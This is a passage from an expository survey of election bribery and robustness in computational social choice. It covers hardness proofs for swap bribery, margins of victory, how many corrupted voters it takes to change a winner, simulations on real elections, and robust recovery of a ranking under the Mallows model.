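For plurality, the briber guesses *p*'s final number of first places and lists the candidates she could put first on each ballot. She then assigns each ballot to one candidate on its list so that *p* reaches the guessed number and every rival stays below it. This is a network flow problem, like sending goods through pipes of limited capacity, and known algorithms solve it quickly. The method still works if each voter has a price and the briber has a budget. For *k*-approval under maximum displacement, however, prices make the problem hard at a limit of 2.

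With one swap on a *k*-approval ballot, the briber's only useful choice is whether to exchange the candidates in places *k* and *k*+1. With two swaps, she can choose who loses a point and who gains it, and her choices on different ballots start to affect one another.

The results for Copeland and Maximin fill two gaps left by Yang and colleagues, who did not determine whether electing *p* is hard under these rules at a Kendall tau distance of 1. Their problem allows the number of bribes to equal the number of voters, so it includes Dey's problem as a special case and must be hard whenever Dey's is.

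Dey's proofs start from satisfiability, the problem of making each variable true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. An example of a clause is "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true". In the version Dey uses, every clause has three conditions, and each variable appears as true in two clauses and as false in two.

The Copeland proof shows how single swaps can encode this. Suppose *p* wins *N* head-to-head contests and no permitted change to the ballots can alter that number. Each variable has two candidates, *a* for "true" and *a′* for "false", who win *N*−2 contests each. Each variable also has a candidate *z* who wins *N*, and each clause has a candidate *y* who wins *N*. For *p* to finish alone in first place, every *z* and every *y* must lose a contest it now wins, and no other candidate may reach *N*.

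One ballot begins *z≻a≻w* and another begins *z≻a′≻w*. Each contest between neighbours on these ballots is so close that one swap reverses it. To make *z* lose, the briber must lift either *a* or *a′* above it. If she lifts *a′*, it has *N*−1 wins and no room for another. On the other ballot she can use her swap to put *w* above *a*, which leaves *a* with *N*−3 wins and room for two more.

She must also make each clause's *y* lose to the candidate for one of the clause's three conditions, which gives that candidate another win. Candidate *a* can take a win from each of the two clauses it appears in, while *a′* can take none. So the candidates that can take more wins correspond to the values she has chosen, and *p* wins alone if and only if those values satisfy every clause.

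### The dispute over Borda with one swap

Dey claims that electing *p* under Borda is hard with one swap per voter, while Yang and colleagues claim, without proof, that it is easy. Both claims can be true only if NP-hard problems have fast algorithms. Both papers later appeared in *Theoretical Computer Science*, Yang and colleagues' in 2019 and Dey's in 2020.

The comparison of swaps in the Borda proof for a limit of three also narrows this question. Moving *p* up one place brings it closer to every rival, while any other swap brings it closer to at most one rival, and by only one point. On a ballot where *p* is not first, moving *p* up is therefore at least as good as any other swap. If *p* is first on no ballot and the briber can change them all, she only needs to move *p* up on every ballot and count the points.

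Dey writes out the Borda proof for maximum displacement. A displacement of 1 allows several swaps on the same ballot as long as no candidate moves more than one place, so *y≻a≻d≻p* can become *a≻y≻p≻d*. The briber can move *p* up and also choose which rivals to push down, and Dey uses those choices to encode the satisfiability puzzle.

For a single swap per ballot, Dey adds only that the same argument works after a small shift of some candidates on the ballots that set the starting scores. But *p* is not first on any ballot in the construction, before or after the shift, so the briber's best swap is always to move *p* up. A computer could solve these elections quickly, so they cannot encode a hard problem. The printed argument therefore fails for swap distance 1, and for footrule distance 2, which permits the same changes. The objection does not apply to maximum displacement, or to Copeland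 and Maximin, where moving *p* past a candidate it already beats gains nothing.

The problem may still be hard even though the proof of hardness is faulty. Any remaining difficulty must come from ballots that already rank *p* first, where a useful swap moves a point from one rival to the rival directly below. Choosing these swaps well looks hard because they can encode an NP-hard puzzle called three-dimensional matching. Given three sets of equal size and a list of triples, each with one element from every set, the task is to choose triples that together use every element exactly once.

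To turn the puzzle into an election, let the first set be ballots that rank *p* first. The second set is the overfull rivals, who each have one point too many for *p* to win, and the third is the rivals with room, who can each take one more point but not two. For each triple, its ballot ranks its overfull rival directly above its rival with room. All other overfull rivals go at the bottom of the ballot, where they can pass points only to each other. There are as many of these ballots as overfull rivals, so each ballot must take a point from a different one, and the points must go to different rivals with room. The briber can do this only if the puzzle has a solution. Each candidate appears once on a ballot, so no two triples may share both a ballot and an overfull rival, but the puzzle stays hard under that condition. Further ballots, on which *p* is not first, set the starting scores. They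 give the briber no real choice, since her best swap there is to move *p* up.

Neither paper contains this construction, and a full proof would have to specify the further ballots. The construction suggests that Dey's conclusion is right even though the printed argument for it is wrong, and that the entry in Yang and colleagues' theorem holds only if *p* is not already ranked first on some of the ballots, but the published proofs do not settle either point.

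### One limit on the total distance

The briber can also have a budget for the whole election instead of a limit on each ballot. *Swap Bribery* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2009) introduced a model in which every swap of neighbouring candidates has its own price, and the cost of an attack is the sum of these prices. It also defines shift bribery, in which the briber may pay only for swaps that involve *p*.

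Individual prices allow for a voter who may be certain about her order of two candidates and nearly indifferent between two others. Baumeister and colleagues express the same idea as a weighted distance. Changing *a≻b≻c≻d≻e* to *a≻d≻c≻b≻e* reverses three pairs (*b* and *c*, *b* and *d*, *c* and *d*), so the ordinary swap distance is 3. The weighted distance is the sum of the voter's weights for those pairs. The briber must keep the total weighted distance over all voters within a bound.

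Stopping a Borda winner is easy in this model if all pairs have equal weight. The briber picks a rival and works out, for each ballot, the smallest distance that reduces the winner's lead over that rival by one point, by two points and so on. She then goes through the ballots one at a time, recording the smallest total distance needed for each possible reduction across the ballots covered so far. There are few enough possible reductions to track because each Borda ballot can change the lead by only a limited number of points.

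With pair-specific weights, even the first step is hard. Baumeister and colleagues prove that stopping a Borda winner is then NP-complete, even if the briber can bribe only one voter. Suppose part of a ballot reads *q≻y≻x*, where *q* is the winner. The pair *q* and *y* has weight 10, and the other two pairs have weight 1 each. Swapping *q* with *y* moves *q* down one place and adds 10 to the distance. Moving *x* above both also moves *q* down one place, but adds only 2. On a long ballot, the set of candidates to move above *q* that adds the least distance depends on the weights between all of them.

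Obraztsova and Elkind had asked whether a single voter's problem stays easy for scoring rules when swaps have different weights. The result shows that it does not under Borda. Under *k*-approval, stopping a candidate from winning remains easy even with pair-specific weights, although other researchers had conjectured otherwise.

### Two goals for a Kemeny ranking

It is easier to plan an attack that lowers a ranking's total distance to the ballots to a threshold than one that makes that ranking the Kemeny ranking, or consensus. Jain and Thakur show how much these goals can differ with a six-vote example from earlier work by Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra. Three voters submit *a≻b≻c*, two submit *a≻c≻b* and one submits *c≻b≻a*. The attacker can delete one vote and favours *a≻c≻b*.

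| Votes counted | Total distance of *a≻c≻b* | Total distance of *a≻b≻c* | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 5 | 5 | tie |
| Without *c≻b≻a* | 3 | 2 | *a≻b≻c* |
| Without one *a≻b≻c* | 4 | 5 | *a≻c≻b* |

To meet a threshold of 3, the attacker should delete *c≻b≻a*, but that makes *a≻b≻c* the consensus. To make *a≻c≻b* the consensus, she should delete a vote for *a≻b≻c*, which leaves the total distance at 4, above the threshold. This second attack works mainly by removing support from *a≻b≻c*.

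For the threshold goal, deleting votes is as easy to plan as changing them. When all deletions have the same price, the attacker removes the ballots furthest from her ranking. Jain and Thakur prove that she can also plan quickly when the prices differ. They also study a problem in which some voters have ranked only some of the candidates and the attacker may fill in the rest. She inserts the missing candidates in the order of her own ranking, each in the place that causes the fewest disagreements.

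Less is known about the consensus. Deleting candidates to make a ranking the consensus is complete for a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP, and Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra conjecture the same for deleting votes. Nobody has classified the case in which the briber pays for each swap. For the threshold goal, deleting candidates is easy when there is only one vote or when the threshold is zero, but the general case is open.

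### Few candidates

Like the proofs for manipulation, these hardness proofs need the number of candidates to grow. With *m* candidates, there are only *m*! possible ballots, however many people vote, and voters with the same ballot are interchangeable. The briber therefore only has to choose how many voters to move from each ballot to each other ballot within the distance limit.

In the seven-voter example, four voters rank *a≻b≻c≻d* and three rank *b≻a≻c≻d*, and *a* leads *b* by one Borda point. Suppose each bribed voter may make one swap. Let *x* be the number of *a*'s supporters who swap *a* and *b*, which reduces the lead by 2, and let *y* be the number of *b*'s supporters who swap *a* and *c*, which reduces it by 1. No other swap helps *b*. Candidate *b* wins alone if 2*x* + *y* ≥ 2, where *x* is at most 4 and *y* is at most 3. The briber therefore needs only one supporter of *a*, or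 two supporters of *b* if *a*'s supporters refuse.

This is an integer program, the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Integer programs are NP-hard in general, but an algorithm known since the 1980s solves them in polynomial time when the number of unknowns is fixed. Here that number depends only on the candidates and the distance limit. Adding voters only makes the constants in the inequalities larger. For Copeland, the briber must also try every possible pattern of head-to-head results, but the number of patterns depends only on the number of candidates.

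The search is easy only when there are very few candidates, because the number of unknowns grows extremely fast as candidates are added. With one swap per voter, there are 72 possible changes of ballot for four candidates and more than 32 million for ten. But when people rank a handful of responses to one prompt, as they may when preference models are trained, there are few enough candidates that NP-hardness offers no protection.

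### Few bribes, and slightly more than the fewest

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, apart from a factor that depends only on one chosen quantity, called the parameter. The integer program shows that bribery is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of candidates. Dey cites work by Dorn and Schlotter and by Bredereck and colleagues on other parameters for swap and shift bribery.

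For the Condorcet rule, the number of bribes also works as a parameter if the distance limit is fixed. Suppose the briber can bribe at most *k* voters and *p* can rise at most *d* places on each ballot. Then *p* can pass at most *kd* candidates, counting repeats, so the attack is impossible if *p* must overtake more than *kd* rivals. Otherwise, two ballots are of the same type if *p* can pass the same of those rivals on both, and the briber never needs more than *k* ballots of any type. With ten bribes and a limit of three swaps, at most 30 rivals matter, and there are about 4,500 useful types of ballot however many people vote. The size of the electorate therefore doesn't add to the difficulty, though searching through the combinations may still take very long.

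A briber with slightly more than the minimum budget may not need to search at all. In the Borda construction by Yang and colleagues, *p* starts 3*k* + 1 points behind every rival, and the briber can elect it with *k* bribes only by solving the exact cover puzzle, which may be hopeless when *k* is 100. With one more bribe, she can pick any *k* + 1 of the voters who correspond to sets and have each of them move *p* up three places. *p* then gains 3*k* + 3 points, which is enough to beat every rival.

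The same reasoning gives an approximation algorithm for shift bribery under Borda when every place that *p* rises costs the same. Suppose the cheapest attack moves *p* up by *T* places in total. Those moves give *p* *T* points and take at most *T* from any one rival, so no rival led by more than 2*T*. Moving *p* up by 2*T* places, on whichever ballots, therefore closes every lead at no more than twice the minimum cost. If *p* reaches the top of every ballot first, it wins anyway. Dey cites approximation algorithms for shift bribery by Elkind and Faliszewski and by Keller and colleagues.

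Under the Condorcet rule, one extra bribe may not be enough, because *p* must gain votes against each rival separately. The briber can instead use a greedy method, always bribing the voter on whose ballot *p* can pass the most rivals against whom it still needs votes. By a standard result on covering problems, with a limit of three swaps this takes at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 times the minimum number of bribes. If six bribes are enough, the greedy method uses at most eleven. NP-hardness can therefore hinder the briber only if her budget is less than twice the minimum.

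## How many corrupted voters it takes to change the winner

Corrupting one voter was enough to change the winner in the seven-voter example, where *a* led *b* by a single vote. In a large electorate, the number of voters a briber needs, even with the best attack, depends mostly on how evenly the honest voters are divided. The number typically grows with the square root of the electorate if they are evenly split, but it is a fixed share of all voters if there is a clear favourite.

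### Counting ballots and counting swaps

The margin of victory is the smallest number of ballots that someone must alter to change the winner. An altered ballot may contain any ranking, however far it is from the original. *Algorithms for Destructive Shift Bribery* (Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski, 2016) points out that this is the same as destructive bribery, and that a small margin can be a reason to check a result for tampering.

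Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind (2013), in *On Elections with Robust Winners*, count swaps of candidates ranked next to each other, rather than changed ballots. Their robustness radius is the smallest total number of swaps, across all ballots, after which the winner no longer wins alone. They think this measure suits elections where voters confuse similar candidates, while the margin of victory suits those where a faulty voting machine can replace whole ballots.

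The two measures can rank the same rules in opposite orders. Suppose 100 voters rank ten candidates and all put *w* first. Half rank the other nine in one order, and half in the reverse order. Plurality, Borda and the Condorcet rule all elect *w*.

| Rule | Swaps needed to stop *w* winning alone | Ballots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 50 | 50 |
| Condorcet | 50 | 50 |
| Borda | 410 | 28 |

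One rival is second on 50 ballots, so one swap on each of them brings it level with *w* under Plurality and also ties their head-to-head contest. Under Borda, *w* has 900 points and every rival has 400. A swap closes that gap by one point, or by two if it exchanges *w* and the rival. But a voter who ranked the rival last can put it first and *w* last, which closes the gap by 18 points. In this election, Borda therefore withstands many small errors, but fewer rewritten ballots than the other two rules do.

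Shiryaev and colleagues also ask how large the radius can be. For any rule that elects a candidate whom everyone ranks first, it is at most *nm*/2. Lifting each of the *m*−1 rivals separately to the top of every ballot would take *nm*(*m*−1)/2 swaps in total, so at least one rival needs *nm*/2 or fewer. Borda comes close to this maximum when there are many voters and candidates. For the Condorcet rule, the largest radius is between about *nm*/6 and 0.183*nm*. For Plurality, it is roughly *n* − *n*/(*m*−1), which barely grows with the number of candidates because a single swap can take a first place from the winner. These figures are for extremely one-sided elections, and most attackers would face a closer one.

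### The gap between two candidates

Under an assumption called impartial culture, each of *n* voters independently submits a random ranking of *m* candidates, with all *m*! rankings equally likely. For two fixed candidates, *a* and *b*, the difference in Borda points on one ballot is the number of places *a* ranks above *b*, which is negative if *b* is higher. This difference has mean zero and variance *m*(*m*+1)/6. Variances of independent ballots add up, so the total gap has standard deviation √(*n*·*m*(*m*+1)/6). In the head-to-head contest, each ballot adds 1 to the margin or subtracts 1, so the margin has standard deviation √*n*.

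With 10,000 voters and ten candidates, the standard deviation of *a*'s lead over *b* is about 428 points in the Borda count and 100 votes head-to-head. Suppose *a* leads by exactly these amounts. The briber gains the most Borda points by reversing a ballot that ranks *a* first and *b* last. This changes *a*'s lead on that ballot from 9 points to −9, a shift of 18, or 2(*m*−1) with *m* candidates. Changing one ballot shifts the head-to-head margin by at most 2 votes. The briber therefore needs to reverse at least 24 ballots to close the Borda gap and 50 to tie the head-to-head contest. About 111 voters rank *a* first and *b* last, so there are enough of these ballots to close the Borda gap.

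Limits on what the corrupted voters will do change the comparison.

| What a corrupted voter may do | Voters needed to close a Borda gap of 428 | Voters needed to close a head-to-head margin of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Submit any ranking | 24 | 50 |
| Make up to three swaps | 107 | 50 |
| Make one swap | 214 | 50 |
| Submit any ranking, but only if she already prefers *b* to *a* | 54 | impossible |

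Swapping *a* with *b* on a ballot closes the Borda gap by 2 points, and each further swap on that ballot closes it by only 1. The head-to-head column stays at 50 because about 1,000 voters rank *a* directly above *b*, and the briber needs only one swap from each voter bribed. Changing the Borda winner therefore takes fewer voters than changing the head-to-head winner if they will submit any ballot, but more if they will change their ballots only slightly. The last row describes manipulation. A voter who ranks *b* just above *a* can gain 8 Borda points for *b* by moving the two to opposite ends of her ballot but, as in the seven-voter example, cannot change the head-to-head result.

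These numbers compare two candidates chosen in advance, so they do not give the winner's margin of victory, since an attacker can pick whichever rival came closest. Under the same assumption, the Borda winner among ten candidates leads the runner-up by about 163 points on average, and ten reversed ballots can close that gap. Under Copeland or Maximin, the margin depends on several head-to-head contests.

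### Coalitions of about √*n* voters

Typical gaps grow with √*n*, while the effect of one ballot stays the same, so the number of corrupted voters needed also grows with √*n*. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved this in 2007 for scoring rules such as Borda. As the electorate grows, the chance that the corrupted voters can change the result tends to zero if their number grows more slowly than √*n*, and to one if it grows faster. Xia and Conitzer extended the result in 2008 to generalised scoring rules, in which each ballot adds fixed numbers to a list of totals and the winner depends only on the order of the totals. These rules include Copeland and Maximin, where the totals are the votes in each head-to-head contest.

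Their theorem left open what happens when the coalition is close to √*n*. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) takes up that case with experiments, and Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, study it mathematically. They make four assumptions:

- The number of candidates stays fixed as the electorate grows.
- The rule treats all voters alike.
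- Voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, which gives every ranking at least some fixed probability δ.
- Every candidate wins with at least some fixed probability ε, however many people vote.

Under these assumptions, a coalition of *c*√*n* voters can almost certainly elect any candidate it likes if *c* is large enough. To see why, consider a random profile and count the fewest ballots that must change for candidate *a* to win. Changing one ballot alters this count by at most one, so by a standard inequality the count rarely differs from its average by more than a few multiples of √*n*. The count is zero whenever *a* already wins, which happens with probability at least ε, so the average cannot be much larger than √*n*. The coalition also needs members who hold the right ballots. Since the rule treats voters alike, a member can stand in for any other voter with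 the same ranking, and a large enough coalition will almost certainly include enough members with each ranking.

This argument establishes a growth rate for the number of corrupted voters, but the number it gives is far too high to be a useful estimate. For three candidates and equally likely rankings, the formula of Mossel and colleagues guarantees a 90% chance of success with about 386√*n* corrupted voters, where *n* is the number of people voting. That is more than the whole electorate if 10,000 people vote, and 386,000 people if a million vote.

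Mossel and colleagues also prove that, for generalised scoring rules, the chance of success rises smoothly with *c*, so there is no critical size at which an attack suddenly becomes possible. For example, if 10,000 voters choose at random between two candidates and the majority wins, a briber who can change any 10 votes can overturn the result about 16% of the time. The chance is about 68% with 50 votes and about 95% with 100.

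Mossel and colleagues also take the smooth rise as a sign that an attack is easy to find in realistic cases, although their theorem does not prove this. Problems that are hard to solve in practice often have a sharp threshold, with their hardest instances close to it, and a smooth rise has no such threshold.

*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) shows that for many common rules, including Borda, the chance that some coalition of *B* voters can change the winner is of order *B*/√*n* until *B* reaches about √*n*, so each extra member adds roughly the same amount. This holds whether or not the members must prefer the new winner. Earlier work had shown only that the chance for a single manipulator under Borda and impartial culture was at most of order 1/√*n* and at least of order 1/*n*⁶⁷.

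Xia also lets voters draw their rankings from different distributions, which an imagined adversary picks from a given set to make influence as likely as possible. Voters must still choose independently, and every ranking must have a probability above some fixed minimum. If a second adversary can then rewrite any fixed share of the ballots, however small, the chance of influence no longer shrinks as the electorate grows, even for a coalition of one voter.

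Under Borda and all other scoring rules with whole-number points except veto, a coalition is much less likely to elect the lowest-scoring candidate than to change the winner in some other way. Xia finds that its chance is of order (*B*/√*n*) to the power *m*−1, because all the candidates must be nearly tied. If we ignore the constants, ten voters out of 10,000 have about a 1 in 10 chance of changing the winner, but with three candidates they have only about a 1 in 100 chance of electing the lowest-scoring one. The constants may be large, however, since Xia notes that they can grow exponentially with the number of candidates.

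### When there is a clear favourite

The √*n* threshold depends on voters being evenly divided. If they lean even slightly towards one candidate, the others win less and less often as the electorate grows, and the fourth assumption of Mossel and colleagues fails. Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, shows this with a majority vote between *a* and *b*. If each voter chooses *a* with probability one half, *a*'s expected lead is zero, and chance alone produces an actual lead of order √*n*. If the probability is higher, the expected lead is a fixed share of *n*. The table compares an even split with a probability of 55%.

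| Voters | Even split: typical lead | Votes to change | 55% for *a*: expected lead | Votes to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 (5%) | 10 | 5 (5%) |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 (0.5%) | 1,000 | 500 (5%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 (0.05%) | 100,000 | 50,000 (5%) |

With 100 voters, a 55% favourite is no safer than the winner of an evenly split vote. With a million voters, the briber must corrupt a hundred times as many to beat the favourite as to change the winner of an evenly split vote. Adding honest voters always increases the number she must corrupt, but if she can corrupt a fixed share of the electorate, adding them protects the result only if they lean the same way.

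Xia proves that in a large electorate, the number of votes an attacker must change is almost certainly zero, of order √*n* or of order *n*, unless her goal is impossible. The result holds for generalised scoring rules with whole-number points, which include nearly all common rules. It assumes that the number of candidates, *m*, is fixed and that voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution. Under impartial culture, an attacker who wants to elect a particular candidate needs to change no votes about one time in *m*, because that candidate already wins.

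The theorem does not hold for every rule that treats voters alike. Suppose there are *n* voters and *b* wins only if it leads *a* by at least *n*^0.75 votes, which is 1,000 votes when *n* is 10,000. If voters are evenly split, a briber who wants *b* to win must change about half that many votes. This number grows faster than √*n* but more slowly than *n*. Xia calls such rules artificial.

The theorem does not establish which case applies to a given election, or how large the electorate must be before the pattern appears. Which case applies depends more on the voters than on the rule. Impartial culture is an extreme case of even division, and many researchers criticise it as unrealistic. In Xia's 2022 model, if no permitted mix of voters brings the result close to a tie, a coalition's chance of changing it is exponentially small until the coalition reaches a fixed share of the electorate.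 Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, can likewise estimate a whole ranking with up to a tenth of the voters corrupted, because they assume that the honest ballots scatter around one central ranking.

### Random swaps in simulated elections

The theorems describe attackers who choose the best ballots to change. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022) instead study how much random error it takes to change the winner, in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*. They replace each ballot with one drawn from a Mallows model centred on it, work out the new winner, and repeat 500 times. The noise level runs from 0, which leaves every ballot unchanged, to 1, which makes all rankings equally likely. With ten candidates, each 0.1 of noise adds an average of 2.25 swaps per ballot. Their main measure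 is the 50%-winner threshold, the lowest noise level at which the original winner wins less than half the time.

The simulations covered 500 elections at each of 16 settings, from complete agreement to completely random ballots. In each election, 100 voters ranked ten candidates. Copeland and Borda had the most robust winners, followed by Bucklin, instant-runoff voting and Plurality. The differences were largest for random ballots, where the average threshold was about 0.2 (an average of 4.5 swaps per ballot) for Plurality and instant-runoff voting and about 0.4 (9 swaps) for the other rules.

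An attacker can change the winner with far fewer changes to the ballots than random error would take. By the same calculation as before, the Borda winner of a random election of this size leads by about 16 points on average. An attacker can close that gap by reversing one well-chosen ballot, or with eight swaps that each exchange the winner with the runner-up. Random error takes about 900 swaps to bring the winner's chance below one half, because most swaps involve neither candidate and the rest partly cancel each other out. A high threshold for random error is therefore no evidence that a result is safe from bribery.

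Which rules are most robust also depends on the elections studied. Shiryaev and colleagues report that Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka, who also considered random swaps, found Plurality robust and Borda fragile when they looked at the least robust election possible under each rule. Only swapping the top two candidates on a ballot changes Plurality scores, whereas every swap changes two Borda scores. This protects Plurality when the result is as close as possible. In the simulations, Plurality does worse because a candidate with few first places but many second places can take the lead after a few swaps.

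In another set of simulations, Boehmer and colleagues reversed each ballot with a probability of 30% or 50%, which splits the voters into two opposed camps. They argue that a winner who owes victory to a slight difference in size between the camps should not be very robust, and that the fragility of Borda, Bucklin and Copeland is an advantage here. Suppose 52 voters rank ten candidates from *c1* to *c10* and 48 rank them in the opposite order. Under Copeland, *c1* wins, but if three of its supporters swap *c1* and *c2*, then *c2* beats every other candidate head to head and wins. Instant-runoff voting still elects *c1* after those swaps, because it eliminates *c2*, which has only three first-place votes, and passes those votes to *c1*. For *c10* to win under instant-runoff voting, some voters would have to move it above *c1* on ballots that rank the two nine places apart.

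### Score leads and fragile winners

A score lead or a margin of victory doesn't always show how fragile a winner is. Boehmer and colleagues compare two Plurality elections that *a* wins by 50 votes to 49. In the first, *a*'s supporters all rank *b* second, and *b*'s supporters rank *a* last. In the second, *a*'s supporters all rank *b* last, and *b*'s supporters rank *a* second. The margin of victory is 1 in both, but a random swap of a voter's top two candidates can give a vote to *b* but not *a* in the first election, and to *a* but not *b* in the second.

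If only one ballot changes in the second election, *b* can win only if one of *a*'s supporters moves *b* from last place to first. But *b* also wins, by 49 votes to 48, if two of *a*'s supporters each swap *a* with their second choice.

An earlier study by the same four researchers (2021) covered only Plurality and Borda in simulated elections. It found that some winners were extremely fragile, and that the minimum number of swaps needed to unseat a winner may be a poor predictor of how that winner fares under random swaps.

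The 2022 paper adds recorded data from Formula 1 seasons, parliaments and councils. Each Formula 1 season is an election in which the races are the voters, the drivers are the candidates, and the points system is a scoring rule. For parliaments and councils, each constituency is a voter that ranks the parties by their local results, and the party with the most first places wins. The researchers left out councils whose constituencies ranked fewer than three parties on average.

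| Elections | Number | 50%-winner threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 seasons, 1981–2018 | 38 | average 0.36; below 0.1 in eight seasons |
| Polish local councils, 2014 | 1,193 without a tie for first | average 0.78; below 0.5 in 98 and below 0.2 in seven |
| UK general elections, 1974–2019 | 12 | at least 0.9 in ten; 0.5 and 0.07 in the other two |

In the 2007 Formula 1 season, the champion finished one point ahead of two rivals. There are 357 ways to swap two drivers who finished next to each other in a race, and 20 of them would have left him without even a tie for first place. One random swap therefore removes him from first place 5.6% of the time, and when the number of random swaps averages five, this happens 22% of the time. An attacker who knew the results could do it with one chosen swap.

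Boehmer and colleagues report a correlation between the score lead and the threshold of 0.66 in Formula 1 and 0.48 in the Polish councils, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. They do not count how often a clear lead went with a fragile winner, but it happened in Formula 1 in 2014, when the champion led by 42 points yet lost 10% of the time at a noise level of only 0.04. In 2008, the champion led by a single point but remained the most likely winner even at a noise level of 0.5.

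The 1994 season shows how a winner can be more vulnerable to random changes than the runner-up. The champion took the title by one point. He won eight of the 16 races, came second in two and did not finish or take part in the other six. Twelve swaps involve him, and ten of them lower his points total and lose him the title. A driver who already finishes first in most of his races can hardly gain from random changes.

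The Polish councils show a similar contrast between two winning parties that each led by one seat. In Ozorków, four of the 87 possible swaps would have removed the winner from first place, while in Księżpol the winner was very robust to random swaps. An attacker could still have overturned either result by changing one constituency, since moving one seat from the winner to the runner-up reverses a one-seat lead.

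The fragile UK result was in February 1974, when Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297. With an average of about 13 random swaps among the 635 constituencies, Labour lost 11.7% of the time. Eight months later, Labour led by 42 seats, and its chance of winning stayed above 99% until the noise level reached 0.1.

The high thresholds for political elections partly reflect the method. A party that did not stand in a constituency never enters its ranking, however much noise the researchers add, so a party that stands everywhere keeps an advantage even when they shuffle every ballot completely. The results also do not show how many people an attacker would have to corrupt, because one swap in this data reverses the order of two parties in a whole constituency, which may take thousands of votes.

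## Recovering a true ranking when some votes are corrupted

In an election, corrupted votes do harm if they change the winner. But when people rank clouds of dots by size, there is a correct order, and each vote is an imperfect report of it. The harm is then how far the ranking recovered from the votes is from the correct one. How large this error can get depends mainly on how closely the honest voters agree.

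### The Mallows model and the Kemeny ranking

In the Mallows model, which dates from 1957, there is a central ranking π₀, and each voter independently submits a ranking π with probability

P(π) = φ^*d*(π, π₀) / Z(φ)

Here *d* is the Kendall tau distance, φ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z(φ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If φ is 0, everyone submits the central ranking. If φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely. With three candidates, central ranking *a≻b≻c* and φ = 0.5, the probabilities are:

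| Ballot | Distance from the central ranking | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *a≻b≻c* | 0 | 38.1% |
| *b≻a≻c* or *a≻c≻b* | 1 | 19.0% each |
| *b≻c≻a* or *c≻a≻b* | 2 | 9.5% each |
| *c≻b≻a* | 3 | 4.8% |

Two candidates who are neighbours in the central ranking appear in the right order with probability 1/(1+φ), which is two thirds here. Voters are more likely to get the order right for candidates who are further apart, and they put *a* above *c* 76% of the time.

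The maximum-likelihood estimate is the central ranking that would make the observed votes most probable. Multiplying the probabilities of all *n* votes gives φ raised to their total distance from the central ranking, divided by Z(φ)ⁿ. Z(φ) is the same for every central ranking, and φ is below 1, so the product is largest for the ranking with the smallest total distance, which is the Kemeny ranking. In the seven-voter example, the total distance of *a≻b≻c≻d* is one less than that of *b≻a≻c≻d*, so the votes are 1/φ times as probable if the first ranking is correct as they are if the second is, which is only twice as probable when φ = 0.5.

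### What an adversary can hide

Liu and Moitra assume strong contamination. Honest votes are drawn from a Mallows model, then an adversary sees all of them and replaces up to a fraction ε with any rankings, with no distance limit. The adversary has unlimited computing power, so NP-hardness gives no protection.

No method can always recover the central ranking exactly under these conditions. The adversary can hide the order of two neighbours in that ranking by corrupting enough votes to tie them, because the votes then look the same whichever candidate is really ahead. This takes a fraction 1/(1+φ) − 1/2 of the votes, which is 17% when φ is 0.5, 2.6% when it is 0.9 and 0.25% when it is 0.99.

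At best, one can recover a ranking close to the central one. Liu and Moitra measure closeness using position vectors, which list the place of each candidate, so *a≻b≻c≻d* gives (1, 2, 3, 4) and *b≻a≻c≻d* gives (2, 1, 3, 4). The distance between two vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries, which is √2 in this example.

Liu and Moitra choose the position distance because it tracks how much corruption it takes to make votes based on one central ranking look like votes based on another. The total variation distance between two Mallows models is the fraction of votes an adversary would have to replace to turn one into the other. They prove that this fraction is within a constant factor of (1−φ) times the position distance, unless the models are so different that the adversary would have to replace a large fraction of the votes.

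Kendall tau distance does not have this property. In a central ranking of 100 candidates, swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on gives a Kendall tau distance of 50 and a position distance of 10. Moving one candidate down ten places instead gives a Kendall tau distance of only 10, but a position distance of 10.5. When φ is close to 1, the two changes are about equally hard to disguise.

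### Liu and Moitra's estimator

For ε below 0.1, Liu and Moitra give a polynomial-time algorithm that almost always finds a ranking whose position distance from the true one is at most a constant times

ε·log(1/ε) / (1−φ)

No method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. The bound does not depend on the number of candidates, although the position distance adds up errors over all of them. On a typical honest ballot, each candidate is about 1/(1−φ) places from its true position. With 1% corruption, ε·log(1/ε) is about 0.05, so the error of the whole estimated ranking is at most a constant times a twentieth of that distance. Liu and Moitra do not work out the constant. Two different rankings are at least √2 apart, so if the bound falls below that, the estimate is exactly right.

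The algorithm estimates each candidate's average place in the honest votes, then sorts the candidates by these estimates. Sorting by the ordinary average of all votes would be the Borda rule, which corrupted votes can distort. The algorithm protects the average by filtering, which works because a small group can move an average only by being far from everyone else. If 5% of voters want to move a candidate's average place by 1, their ballots must put it about 20 places from where the others do, which adds about 20 to the variance of its place. The filter compares the variance with what honest votes should produce and, if it is too high, removes or discounts the most extreme ballots. It must also check weighted sums of places, because colluding voters could move many candidates by a little each.

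To do this, the algorithm needs information about how honest votes vary, which depends on the central ranking it is meant to find. Candidates' places also depend on one another, since two candidates cannot share a place. Liu and Moitra deal with both problems by writing a candidate's place on a ballot as its true place, minus the number of candidates who belong above it but landed below, plus the number who belong below it but landed above. On the ballot *b≻c≻d≻a*, with true ranking *a≻b≻c≻d*, candidate *b* is at 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 and *a* is at 1 − 0 + 3 = 4. In a Mallows model, the subtracted counts are independent across candidates, and so are the added counts, which makes their variances easy to calculate.

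The algorithm starts from a rough estimate of the central ranking, with an error proportional to √ε instead of ε. In each round, it calculates the counts as if the current estimate were correct, filters the votes, and gets a better estimate. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches the bound.

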